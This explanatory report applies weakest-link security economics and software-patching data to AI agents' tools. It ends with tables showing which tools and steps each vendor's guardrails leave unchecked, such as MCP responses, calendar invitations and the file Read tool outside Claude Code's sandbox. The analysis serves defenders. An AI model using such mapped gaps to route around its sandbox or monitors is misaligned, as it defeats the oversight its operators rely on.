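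The release also describes the percentages differently, saying that 72% of servers had at least one sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input, and 9% combined the two. Taken literally, this means the 9% are included in both the 72% and the 13%. The same calculation then gives 22%, 33%, 50% and 75% for two, three, five and ten servers, well below the figures Pynt published. So either the description or the figures for combinations must be wrong.

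Another reason for caution is that Pynt sells a product for this problem. A high-risk rating also means only that a set of servers has both traits, and a host that asks for approval before sensitive calls might still stop an attack. Yosef successfully attacked some real setups, which shows that such combinations can be exploited but not how often. People also don't pick servers at random, and someone who connects an email server may be especially likely to connect a file server too.

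Still, the idea of dangerous pairs seems right, and it changes which gaps matter. Among five or more servers, at least one almost certainly has a sensitive capability, so whether a dangerous pair exists depends almost entirely on whether any server lets in untrusted text. In the calculation that fits the published figures, 22% of servers do. A company that checked all their responses perfectly could leave the other 78% unchecked without leaving a dangerous pair open. But if it missed one of the 22%, untrusted text could reach every sensitive tool the agent has. Sorting the tools correctly is also hard. Outsiders can send invitations to a calendar, for example, even though it looks like the user's own data.

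### When the defender doesn't know the weakest link

Even a company that knows how failures add up may not know which of its tools is easiest to attack. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this problem as an "iterated weakest link." Their model has only one defender, so free riding doesn't affect the results.

The defender protects an asset against several threats, each with its own defence, and ranks the threats by how much it expects each attack to cost the attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to have. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable. For an agent, each threat could be an attack through a different tool.

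In the numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, or $50,000, a round. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. There are 25 threats. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last.

Defences can also interfere with each other, so the total cost can rise faster than the number of defences. Suppose each defence costs $1,000 and each pair in use adds $100, so that k defences cost k + 0.1·k(k − 1)/2 thousand dollars. These prices reproduce the returns that Böhme and Moore report. Suppose also that the attacker gains what the defender loses. Eleven of the threats cost the attacker $25,000 or less, so the defender has to worry only about these.

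| Defences, cheapest attacks first | Cost ($ thousand) | Does an attack succeed? | Return after costs and losses ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 25.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | Yes | 19.0 |
| 10 | 14.5 | Yes | 10.5 |
| 11 | 16.5 | No | 33.5 |
| 12 | 18.6 | No | 31.4 |
| 25 | 55.0 | No | −5.0 |

The best choice is to buy 11 defences and leave 14 threats open, since covering everything would cost more than the asset earns. Nobody attacks through the open threats because it isn't worth the trouble.

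Buying ten defences is much worse than buying none, because the defender pays for almost complete protection and still suffers the attack. A security team with a budget of $14,500 should therefore either ask for another $2,000 or spend nothing.

If 15 threats were profitable for the attacker, defending against them would cost $25,500, slightly more than the loss prevented, so the defender should buy no defences. Adding a few easily attacked tools could therefore take an agent from complete protection to none, even though the cost of each defence hasn't changed.

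The same thing happens if somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose a host vendor's customers absorb $10,000 of each $25,000 loss. An attack then costs the vendor $15,000, less than the $16,500 it would spend to prevent one, so it is better off with no defences. Böhme and Moore note that their model includes only the defender's private costs, so a policy response might be necessary even when the defender is behaving sensibly.

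So far the defender has known every attack's cost. Böhme and Moore then let the true costs differ from the defender's estimates by a random amount with standard deviation σ, measured here in thousands of dollars. At σ = 4, about two thirds of the estimates are within $4,000 of the true cost. They compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after seeing what the attacker does.

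| Uncertainty, σ | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated: defences bought at the start | Repeated: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A little uncertainty makes the one-chance defender buy a twelfth defence as a safety margin, but a lot makes it buy none at all. At σ = 4, buying 11 defences would leave a 79% chance that at least one of the other 14 attacks was cheap enough to be profitable. Under the prices above, buying no defences returns $25,000, while the best alternative, buying 15, returns about $18,600 on average.

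The repeated version is probably closer to how companies work. The defender buys fewer defences at first, waits for an attack to reveal a weak link, then fixes it. At σ = 1 this leads to more attacks, but the defender wastes less money on links that nobody would have attacked. The return on security spending (the loss avoided minus the spending, divided by the spending) rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. At σ = 4, defence is worthwhile only because the defender can react.

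Böhme and Moore give the real example of payment cards in Britain. After banks introduced chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the physical card, and losses from those purchases rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then started issuing PIN readers for online payments. A vendor that adds a guard to its shell should likewise expect attackers to turn to its unguarded tools.

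Böhme and Moore found that, at moderate uncertainty, sunk costs, which defenders can't recover, make them buy more defences at the start of the repeated game. Connecting a classifier to a new tool is mostly a sunk engineering cost, while running it on every call is a continuing computing cost. If their result carries over to agents, vendors whose main expense is engineering should cover more tools at launch than vendors whose main expense is computing.

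Waiting is sensible only if the company notices the attack, can afford the loss and can fix the weakness afterwards. In the example, one attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value. A leak of every customer's records could cost far more, and a company might not discover it for months. The model's attacker also strikes in every round where an attack is profitable, so the defender learns quickly. With real agents, a year without a known breach could mean that a tool is safe or that nobody has attacked it yet.

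### Repairing the damage

A company can also limit what an attack costs. Grossklags and colleagues separate protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, which reduces the loss when one succeeds. A firewall is protection and a backup is self-insurance. In their model a party's expected loss is

p·L·(1 − s)·(1 − H)

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the possible loss, s is the level of self-insurance and H is the group's level of protection. Under the weakest link, one neglected tool can bring H down to zero. A backup of the calendar still works whatever happens to the other tools, so self-insurance is more attractive when protection depends on getting everything right.

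In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags add an attacker who weighs the possible gain against the chance of being caught and fined. They find that paying for both protection and self-insurance is never the best choice in their games. If that holds for agents, some tools without guards have backups instead, which are a form of self-insurance, and a coverage grid would show these tools as gaps. Backups can restore deleted files and moved appointments, but they can't undo an email that the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

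In Böhme and Moore's example, an expected fine of $5,000 per attack would also cut the number of threats profitable to attackers from eleven to six. Defending against those six would cost $7,500, so the vendor could leave the other 19 open and still keep $42,500.

### One defender on many fronts

In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker pays a fixed price for each attack. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, let both sides choose how hard to fight. They found that the defender is at a considerable disadvantage because it has to hold every front, while the attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if the defender has an advantage on each one.

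*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* sets out their solution and proves that it is the only equilibrium. Both sides choose their efforts at the same time. On each target, the chance that the defender holds is its share of the total effort spent there, so if the defender spends 3 and the attacker spends 1, the defender holds with probability 75%. Let v_D be what the defender gains from holding all n targets and v_A what the attacker gains from taking at least one. If v_D is at least (n − 1)·v_A, the defender spends the same amount on every target:

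x_D = v_A·(v_D/(v_A + v_D))^(n+1)

If v_D is lower than that, the defender protects every target equally with probability v_D/((n − 1)·v_A) and otherwise protects none.

The next table applies this to agents with different numbers of tools, where the defender values success at 200 and the attacker values it at 40.

| Tools | Chance that the company defends at all | Effort per tool if it does | Chance that every tool holds | Company's expected payoff |
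|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27.8 | 83% | 138.9 |
| 2 | 100% | 23.1 | 69% | 92.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 16.1 | 48% | 32.2 |
| 6 | 100% | 11.2 | 33% | 0 |
| 11 | 50% | 6.4 | 18% | 0 |

With six tools, the company spends as much on defence as it expects to gain from it. With more than six, it is no worse off defending none of them, and with eleven it defends none half the time. It never guards only some of its tools.

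The researchers then tested these predictions on 96 students, with four targets and the same values. When the attacker's prize was 40, defenders covered all four targets 92% of the time. When it was 80, they covered all four 84% of the time and none 12% of the time, compared with the predicted 83% and 17%. However, defenders spread their effort unevenly, spending widely varying amounts on individual targets where the theory predicted a single fixed amount.

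In another version, whoever spent more on a target always won it. In theory, the defender should again cover every target or none, but should now randomize the amounts so that the attacker can't narrowly outbid the defender. With the larger prize, defenders covered all four targets 62% of the time, none 30% of the time, and one, two or three only 8% of the time.

The attackers followed the theory less closely. In the first version they should have attacked all four targets, because the first bit of effort on each target is the most effective, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. The researchers suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need to win, which may have cost the attackers money. With the smaller prize, attackers who attacked all four targets earned 6.66 on average and those who attacked one earned 3.83, excluding players who spent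 wildly. With everybody included, the gap almost disappears, at 3.13 to 2.84.

A company may guard its shell but not its calendar connector because the tools differ in cost and value, or because it expects more trouble from mistakes than from attackers. These reasons seem more likely than a failure to see that attackers look for gaps. Students with no training in security understood that defending three targets out of four was mostly a waste of money, and a security team presumably understands it too. But the students' four targets were identical in cost and value, and the students knew that an attacker was present.

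### What each model predicts

A list of guarded tools can't show which explanation is right, because their predictions overlap. A vendor that guards its shell first could be choosing its most used tool, the cheapest to guard or the easiest to attack. The dates would help, since a guard that appears shortly after a reported attack on the same tool fits a wait-and-fix strategy better than a plan made at launch. The vendor's costs would also help, because the explanation based on ordinary mistakes fails if the vendor leaves a heavily used tool unguarded when guarding it would be cheap.

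The surrender predictions are harder to test. A company with no guards might have given up because it faced too many threats, or it might never have considered the problem.

| Model | Who chooses the safeguards | Predicted pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer's and Varian's weakest link | Each tool's author | Equal low effort, at the level of the least willing author | Large gaps between authors that last for years |
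| Sum of ordinary mistakes | One company | Cheap and heavily used tools first | Busy tools left open when guarding them is cheap |
| Dangerous pairs | One company | Guards on every tool that reads outside text, or on every tool that can do serious damage | Gaps among both kinds of tool |
| Böhme and Moore, one chance, low uncertainty | One company | Guards on the tools that are easiest to attack, with an unguarded tail | Frequent attacks through the tail |
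| Böhme and Moore, one chance, high uncertainty | One company | No guards | Broad coverage by a company that can't tell which tools are weak |
| Böhme and Moore, repeated rounds | One company | A few guards at first, then fixes after incidents | New guards that appear with no incident before them |
| Clark and Konrad | One company | Equal guards on every tool, or none at all | Guards on some tools only |

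## What software patching shows about reaching every installation

Software patching is a good defence on which to test these predictions because people have counted its gaps. When a company learns of a security flaw in its program, it writes a patch, a new version of the code without the flaw. The patch has to reach every computer that runs the program, much as a guardrail has to reach every tool an agent can call. Version numbers show which computers the patch has missed. Patch coverage is the share of affected installations that have the fix.

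### Half-lives and plateaus

The half-life of a flaw is the time it takes for half of the affected installations to get the fix. If owners patch at a constant rate, the share still unpatched after t days is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, 50% are unpatched after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90.

Suppose a company has 20 installations, each looked after by a different person, and each has a 12.5% chance of still being unpatched after 90 days. On average, 2.5 of them will be unpatched, and the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.875^20, or 93%. The 12.5% is the relevant figure when damage adds up across machines, but if an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, the relevant figure is 93%.

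Many real curves also flatten before they reach zero, at a level called the plateau. The next table compares the company above with one where 9% of installations never get the fix and the rest have the same 30-day half-life.

| Days | Unpatched, no plateau | At least one of 20 unpatched | Unpatched, 9% plateau | At least one of 20 unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | over 99.9% | 54.5% | over 99.9% |
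| 90 | 12.5% | 93% | 20.4% | 99% |
| 180 | 1.6% | 27% | 10.4% | 89% |
| 360 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 85% |

Without a plateau, the company only has to wait. With one, its chance of having a gap never falls below 85%.

These figures depend heavily on the 20 installations being patched independently. If one person updates all 20 at once, the chance of a gap after 90 days is only 12.5%, even though average patch coverage is the same. Most companies probably fall between these two cases.

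### Automatic updates and forgotten copies

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, measured patching on 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners shared data with the antivirus company Symantec. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs from 2008 to 2012. The table gives their medians for eight of the programs.

| Program | Versions with automatic updates | Days to patch half of computers | Days to patch 90% | Updates that reached 90% |
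|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Thunderbird | 3% | 27 | 129 | 35% |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 37% | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 0% | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| Wireshark | 0% | Never | Never | 0% |

Each median includes only the updates that reached that share of computers, so the 90% figures for Firefox and Reader look better than they should. Across all ten programs, 78% of updates reached half of the vulnerable computers during the study, but only 37% reached 90% of them.

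Automatic updates helped. The median time to patch half of the computers was 27 days for versions that updated silently and 41 days for the others. For Reader alone, it was 62 days compared with 97. But automation can't explain all the differences, because Firefox and Thunderbird were patched faster than Word even though far fewer of their versions updated automatically. The kind of user mattered too. Computers with security analysts' software took 18 days, compared with 45 for all users, although there were only 369 such computers.

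Even Chrome, which had updated itself since its first version, took 246 days to reach 90% of installations. An earlier study had found 97% of active copies on a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to copies that people had installed but rarely opened. The earlier study counted browsers as they visited Google's servers, so it missed idle copies. An agent's connectors could produce the same discrepancy. A host vendor that measures guardrail coverage by share of calls would hardly notice a connector that nobody has used for months, though the agent can still call it.

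Bundled copies caused another kind of gap. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and the two patches came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118. Half of the computers had Flash both as a browser plug-in and inside Adobe Air, a program for running web applications. Somebody who updated the plug-in could reasonably think the problem was fixed while the copy in Air remained vulnerable. The researchers confirmed that attackers could use such leftover copies. A typical Windows user at the time also had 14 separate update mechanisms to manage.

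Attackers did not have to hurry, because in the median case at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit (working attack code) became public.

### Owners who missed their own servers

Desktop users may not know that a flaw exists, but people who ran web servers could hardly have missed Heartbleed. This flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, became public on 7 April 2014. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private keys.

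The 100 most popular websites had all patched within 48 hours. Among the top million, the share of secure sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. About 27% of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April were therefore still vulnerable after two months of worldwide publicity.

Patching was also only part of the repair. An attacker might already have taken a server's private key, so its operator needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. In the month after the disclosure, 73% of vulnerable servers were patched, but only about 10% of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% reused the old key, which made the replacement useless, so fewer than 9% of vulnerable sites had both a new certificate and a new key. A count of patched servers would not have shown this, just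 as a count of tools with some guardrail does not show the points in a call where none runs.

Three weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, researchers began emailing the network operators responsible for servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided the operators into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the group still waiting. Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey, and all of them had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. They most often explained the remaining vulnerable servers by saying that they didn't control them or that their own scans had missed them. This sample is small and self-selected, but the experiment supports their explanations, because a list of the affected machines was enough to speed up patching.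 The researchers had left out embedded devices such as printers and firewalls, which were more than half of the vulnerable machines they found, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them.

Log4j is a Java library that other programs include to write logs, so a flaw in it is buried inside those programs. A severe flaw, Log4Shell, became public in December 2021, and the maintainers released a fix within days. According to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were still of vulnerable versions, falling to 13% by 2024. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) put the 2025 figure at 13% again, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, so the share appears to have levelled off. The share of running programs with the flaw could be higher or lower than the share of downloads, because an automated build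 can download the same file many times a day.

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such libraries, blames old version numbers that nobody revisits, libraries that arrive inside other libraries, and confusion about which team should fix them. In some cases the upgrade is also difficult. Moving to a safe version of commons-lang 2.6, another Java library, means rewriting code, and 99.88% of downloads after the fix were still vulnerable. But the fix for jdom2, an XML library, was a small update from version 2.0.6 to 2.0.6.1, and four years later 58% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Nobody being responsible for the upgrade seems a better explanation in that case than difficulty.

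### Fixing the weakest flaws or the easiest ones

A company also has to choose which flaws to fix first. The best evidence on this comes from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed data from customers of Kenna Security. Kenna, which sold software for prioritizing patches, commissioned the work, and its customers were probably more careful than most companies.

Remediation capacity is the share of open flaws that a company can close in a month. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3*, which covered about 300 companies, this was roughly one in ten regardless of company size. A company that closes a tenth of its open flaws each month and gains 1,000 new ones will end up with a backlog of around 10,000. The best performers closed almost a quarter, which would reduce that backlog to about 4,000. By *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, the median capacity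 had risen to about 15%.

Companies closed a quarter of their flaws within 26 days, half within 100 days and three quarters within 392 days. If they had kept closing half of the remaining flaws every 100 days, they would have reached three quarters in 200 days. So they fixed some flaws quickly and left others open for more than a year.

Cyentia measures coverage and efficiency. Its "coverage" is the share of flaws needing a fix that got one, whereas patch coverage counts installations. Efficiency is the share of a company's fixes that went to flaws needing them. In practice, a flaw needs fixing if attackers exploit it or exploit code exists.

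Suppose 100 of a company's software flaws need fixing. One common policy is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. By the figures in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* (2018), this policy would catch 53 of the 100 with about 171 fixes, an efficiency of 31% (the share of fixes that go to flaws that need them). A model that predicts exploitation would catch 62 with about 102 fixes. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) found that real companies caught 70% of the flaws with known exploits at an efficiency below 20%. At that rate, catching 70 of the 100 would take more than 350 fixes.

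That is not much better than choosing at random. About a third of all published flaws turned up inside companies, and 5% of all published flaws both turned up there and had known exploits. So about 15% of the flaws companies faced were dangerous by this measure, and fixing flaws at random would have had the same efficiency. Companies had closed about 60% of all their flaws and 70% of the dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because these figures don't all use the same method of counting flaws, but companies seem to have favored the dangerous ones only mildly, if at all.

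The timing data is less discouraging. In the third volume, companies closed half of the flaws with known exploits in 63 days, compared with 111 days for the rest. But they fixed flaws with the lowest severity scores fastest, and flaws with the maximum score of 10 were among the slowest to be fixed.

The speed at which companies fixed flaws varied far more by software vendor than by whether an exploit was known. Companies took 37 days to fix half of the flaws in Microsoft's products, 63 days for Google's and 549 days for Oracle's, which makes them about 15 times as fast with Microsoft's flaws as with Oracle's. A known exploit made them less than twice as fast. Cyentia Institute credits scheduled releases and automatic distribution for the faster fixes, and adds that Oracle's Java is notoriously hard to update without breaking something.

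Vendors' products run on different kinds of machine, which could explain part of that gap. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 5* partly controls for this by comparing flaws on Windows machines alone. Companies fixed 68% of the flaws in Microsoft's software within a month, but only 30% of those in other vendors' software. They also took 369 days to fix half of the flaws on network appliances, compared with 36 days on Windows machines.

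So defenders mostly fix what is easy to fix, and they move somewhat faster on flaws that attackers are known to use. This is close to what the sum of ordinary mistakes predicts, with the easiest and most common items fixed first. Some evidence also fits Böhme and Moore's defender, who waits for an attack and then reacts. After a flaw in OpenSSL became public in 2002, one wave of patching followed the announcement and a second followed the release of a worm that exploited it.

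Choosing better which flaws to fix first would help more than fixing them faster. In simulations for the eighth volume, which used data from 500 companies, starting with flaws that had public exploit code was 11 times as effective as prioritizing by severity score. Even so, 95% of active machines had at least one flaw with a 10% or higher chance of exploitation. Cyentia's simulations add up risk across a company, so a large improvement in the total may still leave an attacker with many machines to choose from.

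### Known-exploited flaws in 2025

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which federal agencies must patch by set deadlines. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Coverage was this low even though these flaws should be the best patched if defenders fix the weakest links first. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample was 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

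Qualys, a security company, contributed more than a billion patching records to Verizon's work. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* on the Qualys blog, explains that companies closed more instances (single flaws on single machines) than ever, and still took a median of 9 days from detection to closure. But the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% in 2024, and the share still open eventually levelled off at 9%.

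The 9% plateau, which means that 91% of instances get fixed, and Verizon's 26% can both be true if a "full" fix means fixing every affected machine in an organisation. If each machine had an independent 9% chance of being missed, an organisation with 14 affected machines would fix all of them 27% of the time (0.91^14). The same reading would explain the two medians, because most machines get the patch quickly and the organisation then waits for its slowest. This is only a guess about how the numbers relate, and misses are unlikely to be independent. If it is right, the same patching effort looks quite good when measured by the average machine but poor when measured by the weakest link.

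Abbasi concludes that people can't patch any faster and that automation has to take over. Qualys sells automation, so this conclusion deserves some scepticism, but the automatic updates in Nappa and colleagues' data also support it.

The outside companies that organisations depend on also have wide gaps. Only 23% of them had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a second login check) on their cloud accounts, although turning it on requires no new code. Resolving half of the weak password and excessive permission problems that Verizon tracked took almost eight months.

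### Fixes for MCP servers

Before users can install a fix for an MCP server, its maintainer has to write one. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tracked 53 reported flaws that could let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation. When maintainers fixed a flaw, they did so an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 as a high priority. In nine cases they replied without fixing the problem, and in three they didn't reply.

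The ten desktop programs did much better at this stage. Patching was under way within a week of disclosure for 77% of their flaws. Companies such as Google and Microsoft wrote many of these programs and often knew about a flaw before the public did, whereas a volunteer may first learn of one from the public report.

The 37.3 days measure how quickly maintainers write fixes, but patch coverage also depends on how quickly users install them. If a fix takes 37 days to appear and then spreads with a 30-day half-life, half of the installations are still vulnerable 67 days after the report, and an eighth are after 127 days. The 30-day half-life is an assumption, and the real one probably depends on where the server runs. The operator of a remote server can update it once for every user, which is even better than Chrome's automatic updates. A server on the user's own machine may stay at whatever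 version the user first installed.

Flaws in shared code would spread differently. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of the host applications they studied use one of MCP's official software kits. A fix to a kit could therefore help most hosts, but each developer still has to adopt the new version and ship it, as with Log4j. The other 19% use their own code to communicate with servers, so their developers would have to fix any flaw they share with the kit separately. Hosts also have fewer safeguards than ordinary software developers, who can check a library against databases of known flaws and pin it to a safe version before any of its code runs.

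### Where the comparison fails

A patch removes a known flaw, so installing it on every machine ends the problem for that flaw, however many times an attacker tries it. Most guardrails that screen content only lower the odds that an attack succeeds, so their strength still matters even when they cover every tool. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful attempts and runs on every tool, an attacker with 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

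Copying a patch to one more computer takes almost no work, but a guardrail may need an adapter for each tool, which is code that translates the tool's inputs and outputs into something the guardrail can check. This makes extending a guardrail to a new tool more like the commons-lang upgrade, which needed new code and which almost nobody made. Patching figures may therefore overstate how many third-party tools guardrails will reach. However, a host vendor doesn't have to persuade millions of computer owners to act, because every call already passes through its own program. For checks that work on any tool's text, a single release might cover every call.

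Patched software also stays patched unless somebody reinstalls an old version, whereas a tool can change after its guardrail is written. Kraishan, after a census of 21,643 MCP servers, called the ecosystem's instability "structural". An adapter written for a calendar connector in May may miss a field that the calendar company adds in June, and the vendor's list of guarded tools wouldn't show the gap. Gaps in patching can be counted because a version number reliably identifies the code. A tool can change while keeping the same name, so a vendor would have to keep retesting its guardrails to know its coverage.

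## Which tools vendors' guardrails cover

Vendors' own documentation is the best available evidence of what guardrails cover, because nobody can scan agents for missing guardrails the way researchers scanned for unpatched servers. It often lists the tools that a guardrail doesn't reach. These lists are probably reliable, since a vendor has little reason to invent a gap in its own product. But they describe coverage when the customer has turned everything on and set it up correctly, so real coverage may be lower. Vendors also revise the lists often, so each entry below includes the date on the vendor's page if there is one.

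### Checks on content

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. Its tool guardrails can run before and after a tool call. But according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, as of March 2026, they apply only to function tools, which developers write as functions in the agent's own code. They don't apply to hosted tools such as web search, which run on OpenAI's servers, or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files.

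By September, developers could also attach OpenAI's tool guardrails to local MCP servers, according to Arcjet, a company that sells a security product for agents and reviewed OpenAI's documentation that month. Arcjet has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps in OpenAI's guardrails, but this finding favors OpenAI, because Arcjet's own product can't block calls to MCP servers in this toolkit.

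The SDK can also check the user's input and the final output. When several agents work in a chain, it checks input only at the first agent and output only at the last. If one agent reads a customer's message, a second issues a refund and a third writes the reply, neither check covers the agent that issues the refund. By default, the input check runs at the same time as the agent, so a tool may already have run when the check finds a problem. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, which adds some delay. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* still listed the limits on chains and advised developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

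Microsoft Foundry can check tool calls and tool responses, but the checks have no effect on tools that don't support them. An unofficial copy of a Microsoft page from April 2026 lists eight tools that do. Three work on the web (Bing Grounding, Bing Custom Search and Browser Automation), three search a company's own data (Azure AI Search, SharePoint Grounding and Fabric Data Agent), and the other two are Azure Functions and OpenAPI. Foundry agents can also use MCP servers, but these are not on the list. A customer could therefore turn on a check for tool responses and still have nothing scanning what an MCP server returns.

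Both tool checks were still in preview in June 2026, according to Microsoft. Its guardrails overview from that month doesn't include the list of tools, and Microsoft may have added some since April. According to the overview, the guardrails apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service, so a company that builds an agent elsewhere and registers it in Foundry gets none of them. Foundry's spotlighting feature, which marks outside text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions, works only for models, not agents.

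Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, has the largest gap in coverage by default. Developers can attach a guardrail to its Converse API, through which applications exchange messages with a model. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, this guardrail evaluates prompts and the model's written responses, but not tool definitions, tool-call arguments or tool results.

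AWS lets customers choose where to attach its guardrails, so the same classifier can cover none of an agent's tool calls or most of them. As of August 2026, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that model-level guardrails cover only the prompts and responses that the model handles, and it gives developers code for adding checks around tools. Customers can also use a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that the gateway could test each request against the customer's rules, and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that it could also run the content checks.

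Google's Model Armor has an integration for MCP that screens tool calls, tool responses and tools' error messages, which a malicious tool author could also use for prompt injection. It doesn't screen lists of tools and resources (files and other data that a server offers). Google Cloud says the project-wide minimum filters don't apply to Google's own MCP servers that aren't on its list of supported products.

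None of these four vendors checks the listing step, when the model reads every tool's description, including those of tools it never uses. Amazon and Google explicitly exclude this step, Microsoft has no checkpoint there, and OpenAI's tool guardrails start only when the model calls a tool.

### Limits on what a tool can reach

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code for a customer's projects, and by default a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact. As of August 2026, the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a customer configures. GitHub warns that the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution.

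Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox with much the same scope. As of October 2026, it restricts shell commands and any programs those commands start. It doesn't cover file tools, web tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that the user has set to run automatically), and Anthropic states that local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting.

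The most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads, according to *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's August 2026 guide for its staff and students. If a user sets the sandbox to block a folder, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's own Read tool can still open the files.

Claude Code's permission rules allow a tool call, refuse it or make the program ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, they apply to all tools, including MCP tools. But the program applies them before the tool runs, so they have no effect on what the tool returns.

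| Guardrail | Date | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrails | March 2026; local MCP added by September | Function tools; local MCP servers, if configured | Hosted tools; built-in shell, computer and file-editing tools |
| Microsoft Foundry, tool checks | April 2026 | Eight listed tools | All other tools, including MCP servers |
| Amazon Bedrock, guardrail on the Converse API (AWS) | Undated | Prompts and model responses | Tool definitions, arguments and results |
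| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, gateway (AWS) | June 2026 | Requests that pass through the gateway | Tools connected another way |
| Google Model Armor, MCP integration (Google Cloud) | Undated | Tool calls, responses and errors on supported Google servers | Tool lists, resources, unsupported Google servers |
| GitHub Copilot, firewall | August 2026 | Processes started through the Bash tool | MCP servers, setup steps |
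| Claude Code, sandbox (Anthropic) | October 2026 | Shell commands and programs they start | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks |
| Claude Code, permission rules (Anthropic) | May 2026 | All tools, before they run | What the tools return |

### The example agent in the table

Suppose a company builds the five-tool agent once with each of these products and turns on every available guardrail. It uses the product's own shell and browser where it can. It connects the calendar as a remote MCP server, which the Agents SDK treats as a hosted tool, and runs the train timetable's MCP server locally. In the Agents SDK and Foundry, the company writes the email tool itself, using Azure Functions for Foundry. In the two coding agents, email probably comes through another MCP server.

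In the next table, "both" means the guardrail covers the call and the response. "Call" includes limits on what the tool can reach while it runs.

| Guardrail | Shell | Browser | Email | Calendar connector | Train timetable | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK tool guardrails | None | None | Both | None | Both | 4 of 10 |
| Foundry tool checks | None | Both | Both | None | None | 4 of 10 |
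| Bedrock guardrail on the Converse API | None | None | None | None | None | 0 of 10 |
| Copilot firewall | Call | None | None | None | None | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Code sandbox | Call | None | None | None | None | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Code permission rules | Call | Call | Call | Call | Call | 5 of 10 |

The calendar connector has the least coverage, since only the permission rules apply to it. No guardrail in the table checks what the calendar returns, which can include invitations from outsiders. Three guardrails cover shell calls, but none inspects the output, which can include text from a downloaded file.

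Coverage of the same service can depend on how it is connected. If the calendar company publishes its interface in the OpenAPI format, the calendar could be connected to Foundry that way. The tool checks would then cover both the call and the response, and Foundry's total would rise from four cells to six.

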